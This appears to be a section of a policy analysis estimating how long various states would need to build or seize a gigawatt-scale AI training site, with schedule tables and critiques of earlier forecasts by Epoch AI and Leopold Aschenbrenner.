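In one respect, an AI site is much easier to build than the Manhattan Project's plants were, because it uses products that companies have already installed elsewhere. The Manhattan Project had to invent its processes while it was building the plants, and it nearly failed to produce K-25's main component, a nickel barrier with microscopic holes.

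### Can a state get round this by owning the companies?

One view is that no state can build a frontier site without companies, because Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML could each stop the project. The opposite view is that companies don't limit a state that owns them or can give them orders. China is the usual example, since its government owns the grid companies and large builders, and state investors are among the biggest shareholders in SMIC and CXMT.

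The second view fits power and construction well. If a state-owned grid company or builder already knows how to do the job, the government can make its project the priority without a tender or a negotiation over profit. China can do this for every part of the site except the chips.

It works much less well for chips. China's government has put tens of billions of dollars into the industry since 2014 and has first claim on whatever SMIC and CXMT produce, but the country is still short of memory and lithography machines.

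A government's power to give a company orders is also limited when the company's factories are in several countries. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. A government that took control of Nvidia would be similarly vulnerable, because it would control the designs and the orders but none of the factories.

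The first view also has a weakness, because it assumes a state would need every supplier's help forever. A state that has received its 350,000 GPUs can keep using them if relations with the supplier break down. With a stock of spare parts and the current software, it could probably run the site for several years, though its chips would fall further behind newer ones. Suppliers have the most power before delivery, and a government can reduce their power by paying early and taking the chips as soon as its halls are ready.

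Companies also rarely want to refuse a large government order. For most states, the risk is that another government will block the sale. The US government decides who may buy Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch government controls exports of ASML's machines.

The table compares what three kinds of state could get by giving orders to firms on their own territory. The last column describes a country such as France or Italy.

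| Input | United States | China | Mid-sized European state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Enough for one site, from Nvidia's deliveries | Enough by 2028 or 2029, at lower performance | No |
| HBM | Only what is already in Nvidia's supply, until Micron's US factories make it | Small amounts so far | No |
| Lithography | No complete machines | Older types, in small numbers | No, apart from the Netherlands |
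| Large gas turbines | Yes, from GE Vernova | Yes, mostly with foreign designs | Yes, in a few countries |
| Large transformers | Some | Yes | Often |
| Grid operation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Construction | Yes, through contractors | Yes | Partly |
| Cluster operation | Yes, if the engineers stay | Yes, if the engineers stay | Probably not at this scale |

Even the United States and China could not be sure of keeping the engineers. When the US government took over the railroads in December 1917, most managers and workers stayed in their jobs until it handed the lines back in 1920, but they had few other places to run a railroad. An engineer who can keep 50,000 GPUs working has offers from a dozen companies, some of them abroad, so a government that seized a company might lose many of the people who knew how to run its machines within a few months.

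## Adding up the schedule: total time for different states

A government cannot sign large contracts until it has permission and money. After that, different firms can make the chips, arrange the electricity and put up the halls at the same time, so only the slowest of the three holds up the opening. Crews then install and test the last racks. The total is:

total time = authorisation + the longest of (chips, power, buildings) + installation and testing

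Authorisation time runs from the decision to the first large contract. The chip time ends when the last rack reaches the site, the power time when the site can draw a full gigawatt, and the building time when the last hall is ready for racks. Installation and testing should take three to five months, based on the first building at Stargate Abilene and the 150 days Epoch AI allows after the roof is finished.

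The formula simplifies a real project in two ways. An agency may be able to order transformers before it has full approval, which starts the lead time for power earlier. A campus also opens in stages, and its first building should be running eight to ten months before the last one. The totals below are for the whole gigawatt.

The table applies the formula to five cases. All figures are in months from a decision in December 2026.

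| Case | Authorisation | Chips | Power | Buildings | Installation and testing | Total | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US procurement | 18–48 | 15–21 | 18–36 | 21–27 | 3–5 | 42–89 | Authorisation, then power or buildings |
| US emergency program | 2–6 | 3–9 | 12–24 | 12–27 | 3–5 | 17–38 | Buildings, with power close behind |
| US seizure of a running site | 1–6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1–3 | 2–9 | Legal authority |
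| Mid-sized state that can buy chips | 12–24 | 15–21 | 30–60 | 21–27 | 3–5 | 45–89 | Power |
| China, with its own chips | 3–6 | 21–30 | 12–24 | 20–30 | 3–5 | 27–41 | Chips, with buildings close behind |

The low totals apply if everything goes well, and the high totals if everything goes badly. Either extreme is rare, so most projects should finish well inside these ranges.

### A US agency under ordinary rules

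An agency that followed its usual procedures would open the site between mid-2030 and spring 2034. Most of that range comes from how long authorisation takes. A department with strong political support could break ground in 18 to 24 months and open the site in 42 to 65 months. If authorisation takes the usual three to four years, the total is 60 to 89 months.

Past projects suggest that this estimate is not too pessimistic. Frontier took 60 months from tender to full operation, and El Capitan took 81. The NSA's data center in Utah took about five years from its first funding to its opening. All three were far smaller than a gigawatt, although the two supercomputers had to wait for new chips.

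The estimate of 18 to 36 months for power assumes that the agency picks a site where the grid has spare capacity, or runs the site on small gas turbines. An agency that chose its site for other reasons would probably wait longer. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026), citing the property firm JLL, puts the average wait for power in the United States at four years, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data center. With a four-year wait for power, the total would be 69 to 101 months.

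### A US emergency program

The emergency case assumes that Congress provides the money within weeks, the Defense Production Act is still in force, and the agency can skip the tender. The agency could then sign contracts in two to six months and take Nvidia racks from current production.

The low total of 17 months is also possible only with a large empty building, like the warehouse xAI used for Colossus 2, and an existing power plant nearby. With new halls, the total is 26 to 38 months, so the site would open between early 2029 and early 2030. Rules for classified work might add another 6 to 12 months.

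At the midpoint of each range, the emergency program takes a little over two years and ordinary procurement a little over five. About four-fifths of the difference comes from faster authorisation. Priority for chips and power equipment accounts for the rest, but the time it saves is limited because crews still need most of two years to build the halls.

### Seizing a running campus

Taking over a commercial site is by far the fastest route because the chips, power and buildings are already there. Colossus 2 or Stargate Abilene would be large enough.

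The main delay would be getting the legal right to take over the site, which would probably require a new law or the owner's agreement. The agency would then need a month or more to take over the accounts, cut off the owner's remote access and check the machines.

The estimate of two to nine months applies if the owner's engineers stay. If most of them left, the government would need two to three years to build a team that could use the whole site for one training run, though it could run smaller jobs sooner.

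Seizing a site also adds no computing capacity to the country. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and they would all have to find other chips or do without.

### A mid-sized state that can buy chips

The most useful 2026 figures for other countries come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It estimates how long a large operator needs to open a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. The table shows the estimates for five of them, along with their grid queues, which the Carnegie Endowment took mostly from the International Energy Agency.

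| Country | First chips running (months) | All 100 MW running (months) | Reported grid queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 | Not listed |
| United States | 24 | 36 | 1–3 years |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 | Not listed |
| Germany | 42 | 54 | Up to 7 years |

The first column averages the times for two ways of getting power, a grid connection and small gas generators on site. The United States figure starts from Epoch AI's records, in which sites with their own power took 13 months on average and grid-connected sites took 25. The paper raises these to 18 and 30 months because queues have lengthened and because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. The second column adds an assumed 12 months for every country. The figures for most other countries are based on only a few comparable projects, and the paper gives them moderate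 to low confidence.

These times are probably too short for a state-run gigawatt site. They start when a company announces the project or begins construction, so they leave out finding the land, planning and most permits. The sites are also a tenth of the size, and a gigawatt site would have to connect to a much stronger part of the grid. In the five-case table, the range of 30 to 60 months for power runs from the British figure, minus installation time, to the lower end of the British grid queue. A state with plenty of gas could run the site on small turbines instead, as in the United States, and might finish in 36 to 65 months.

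The 12 to 24 months for authorisation are also an assumption, but the European Union's experience suggests they are reasonable or even optimistic. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in AI Gigafactories, its plan to support large computing sites across the EU. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

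The Emirates can move faster because officials can tell the state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and two million in January 2028, 32 months after the project was announced. The project may need more American approvals to keep to that schedule, because the November 2025 approval covered only about 88,000 H100e. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also left the war between the United States and Iran out of their 22-month figure. Their two war scenarios delay construction in the Emirates by six months and by a year.

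Chips are unlikely to affect the schedule in Britain or Germany. They take 15 to 21 months, and even with another six months for a licence they would arrive before the power. A government there could order its chips a year or more after the power equipment and get a newer generation without delaying the opening.

### A state that makes its own chips

China could put Huawei's chips into a state site in 27 to 41 months, between spring 2029 and spring 2030. Huawei could start setting chips aside as soon as Beijing decided, so the two to three years needed to collect them would overlap with permitting. The project would take 27 months if the government took everything Huawei makes with Chinese memory, and 41 months if it took about half.

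The buildings could take nearly as long. Each building at Huawei's Horinger campus takes about two years, and the Chinese government would have to build the equivalent of eleven such campuses at once. It has enough builders, but nobody has shown that Huawei can install and connect over a million accelerators in one place.

For a country that starts almost from nothing, the chips take longer than everything else put together. Its first accelerators would start running sometime between about 2032 and 2036, and filling a whole site would take longer.

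### What halving one wait saves

Three of the waits run in parallel, so shortening one of them often saves no time overall. The table uses the middle of each range and shows how many months a government would save by halving one wait and leaving the others unchanged.

| Case | Total | Authorisation | Chips | Power | Buildings | Installation and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US procurement | 64 | 16.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
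| US emergency program | 27.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| US seizure of a running site | 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-sized state that can buy chips | 67 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| China, with its own chips | 34 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under ordinary US rules, halving the wait for power saves only three months because the buildings are not ready much before the power is. In the emergency program, power and buildings take about the same time, so a government gains little by speeding up only one of them. Halving both times would save almost ten months. In China, the same is true of chips and buildings, and halving both times would save about seven and a half months.

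Faster chip deliveries save almost no time in these cases, though governments tend to worry most about chips. The exception is a state that has to build its own chip industry first, where halving the wait for chips would save between two and a half and five years.

A mid-sized state gains the most from faster power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach the same conclusion for private investors. In their model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that is $5.5 billion for each year of delay. The model site's chips would rent for about $19 billion a year, but a company that opens late also pays for its chips later and still earns most of the rent in the end. A government in a hurry for military reasons might value a year at closer to $19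 billion, or more.

### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

The best-known estimate of what a government could do is for a project much larger than one gigawatt. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI newsletter, July 2025) considers a project started by the US government that pools private companies' AI chips and spends about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. It concludes that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time of publication and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4.

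One of two estimates of the computing is based on spending. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's about $244 billion. The estimate assumes three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% going on hardware, and chips that give 30% more computing per dollar each year. A training run lasting 100 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed would then do 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

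The other starts with Nvidia's sales. American buyers' projected spending on AI hardware, about $230 billion a year on average, would buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, those chips would do 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations, close to the headline figure. The model site's 0.9 million H100e would do about 6 × 10²⁷ in the same time, a thirtieth as much.

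This estimate covers what the United States could do by pooling its companies' chips, so it does not give the time a state would need to build a site itself. Even in the version that starts with money, the government would have to buy roughly as much hardware as all American companies together were expected to buy. Berg and Ho attribute much of the gain to pooling, which they think would alone move AI training forward by about a year.

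The estimate also leaves out most of the waiting. It assumes political support and ample money, and concentrates on physical limits. It mentions that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that a developer has to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, which takes time no matter how many chips it has. For extra electricity, it relies partly on requisitioning power plants under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the Act's requisitioning authority expire in 1953.

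#### The power figure

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start with 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, assume that hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, and add 10% for cooling and losses. This gives about 18.5 gigawatts at full load, which they multiply by 40% utilisation to get 7.4.

That last step is a mistake. In their calculation of the training run, the same 40% is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that a run achieves. A chip that spends time waiting for data does less arithmetic but still uses most of its power. According to Newkirk and colleagues, servers in large training runs draw 70% to 80% of their rated maximum on average. Epoch AI now says that whole AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity, including idle time and maintenance.

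| Share of full power | Power for 27 million H100e (GW) |
|---|---|
| 40%, as Berg and Ho assume | 7.4 |
| 60% | 11 |
| 75% | 14 |
| 100% | 18.5 |

The corrected average is about 14 gigawatts. Builders have to size the substations and cooling for the peak, so the site would need at least 18.5 gigawatts of capacity, and 20 to 24 at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. At the model site's ratio of computing capacity to power, 27 million H100e would need 30 gigawatts of facility power, compared with about 16 at the ratio planned for the whole of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus.

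The correction changes the argument about where the electricity would come from. Berg and Ho note that American developers had newly planned 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants for 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 14. Their alternative was to expand the site at Abilene, Texas, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from nearby plants. At 7.4 gigawatts, this would have taken about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 14 gigawatts, it would take about 7% or 20%, and customers would notice losing a fifth of their state's generation.

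#### The forecast against the end of 2026

The chip forecast seems to have come true a year early. The world now has an estimated 37 million H100e, and if three-quarters of that is still in the United States, the country already has about 28 million. The estimate is rough, and it includes Google's and Amazon's chips, which Berg and Ho left out.

Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The Apollo program peaked at 0.8%, so private companies were already spending well above the level Berg and Ho imagined for a national effort. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has been promised a little over $5 billion, about 4% of the lower annual figure.

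No single site comes close to the size of the national project. Colossus 2 has about 1.74 gigawatts of facility power. The uncorrected figure of 7.4 gigawatts is four times that, and 14 gigawatts is eight times. The five largest sites together have 4.9 million H100e, less than a fifth of the project's 27 million. A site for all 27 million would need about as much power at peak as the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have combined. The government would have to link dozens of campuses for one run, which operators have only done at a much smaller scale. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected that the largest ordinary training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e, about a tenth of the national project's total.

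### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an earlier forecast in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* assumed that training runs would keep growing about tenfold every two years and that each H100-equivalent would need one kilowatt.

| Year | Forecast for the largest cluster | What happened, or the largest site now planned |
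|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e, 0.1 GW | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100e, 0.14 GW of IT power |
| 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million H100e, 1.25 GW of IT power |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | Fairwater Wisconsin: 4.5 million H100e, 2.26 GW of IT power |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | None |

Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026, made two and a half years ahead, was very accurate. His projection for 2028 looks too high by a factor of about two for computing and more than four for power. The power figure is further off partly because he expected little improvement in efficiency, whereas the chips due in 2028 should need less than half a kilowatt for each H100e.

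Aschenbrenner correctly expected power to be a bigger constraint than chips, but thought companies could build combined-cycle gas plants in about two years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, notes that the wait for the largest turbines has since reached six years.

Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the cloud companies and AI developers to form a joint venture with the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Defense Department, and together they would build a trillion-dollar cluster at record speed. The chapter gives no construction schedule. In December 2026 the government is leasing land to private developers, which is a long way from such a project, although the predicted dates have not passed.

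### How far the record moves during construction

A schedule also has to allow for what other builders do in the meantime. If the record for power at one site keeps doubling every ten months, as in Epoch AI's trend, it will grow by a factor of 2^(m/10) during a build that takes m months.

The table starts from Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts of IT power and adds two slower rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every year. The slowest rate, a doubling every 21 months, comes from current plans, under which the largest site, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

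| Length of the project | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 times (6.6 GW) | 4 times (5 GW) | 2.2 times (2.8 GW) |
| 36 months | 12 times (15 GW) | 8 times (10 GW) | 3.3 times (4.1 GW) |
| 48 months | 28 times (35 GW) | 16 times (20 GW) | 4.9 times (6.1 GW) |

The model site has 0.77 gigawatts of IT power, or 62% of the current record. It would have 12–28% of the record at that time after 24 months, 5–19% after 36 months, and 2–13% after 48 months.

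The sites planned for 2028 fall well short of the ten-month trend. Extended from Colossus 2, the trend reaches 4.3 gigawatts by the second quarter of that year, nearly twice what Fairwater Wisconsin should have. By the end of 2028 it reaches 7 gigawatts, and Epoch AI lists no site that would have a third of that by then. Computing capacity also falls behind its seven-month trend. Colossus 2 is almost exactly on that trend, but the trend passes eight million H100e in the second quarter of 2028, when Fairwater should have 4.5 million.

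The list of planned sites could be incomplete, because Epoch AI includes a future site only if construction has started and the builders have a good chance of finishing it. But new campuses have taken more than two years to reach a gigawatt, so almost any site that will be much larger than that by mid-2028 should already be visible in satellite images. The list could still miss a faster conversion like Colossus 2, which took 15 months. It becomes a poor guide from 2029, when the 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio and SpaceX's plans could both raise the record.

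The ten-month trend is nonetheless unlikely to last four years. It would put 35 gigawatts of IT power at one site by the end of 2030. With cooling, that is about the peak electricity demand of Great Britain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The slowest rate in the table gives about 6 gigawatts of IT power, or 7 to 8.5 with cooling, which falls in that range.

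Even if the record grew at the slowest rate, a government that took three years to build would need more than four gigawatts of IT power to match it on opening day, over five times as much as the model site. The larger site would also need about five times as much electricity and as many electricians, so it would probably take longer to build, and the record would rise further in the meantime. France and Australia have plans for gigawatt-scale sites, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

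Newer chips would make up for some of the loss. AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, so a gigawatt site that installed its chips three years from now might hold 2.5 million H100e instead of 0.9 million. To benefit, the government would have to order its chips as late as the rest of the schedule allowed.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that small and middle powers cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They think these states should aim to control the computers that run AI models for their own users. The states have had reason to want this since June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones,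 so it switched the models off for everyone, including government users in allied countries. A gigawatt site that opened too late to train the largest models could still run many copies of smaller ones, if the state had models it was free to use.
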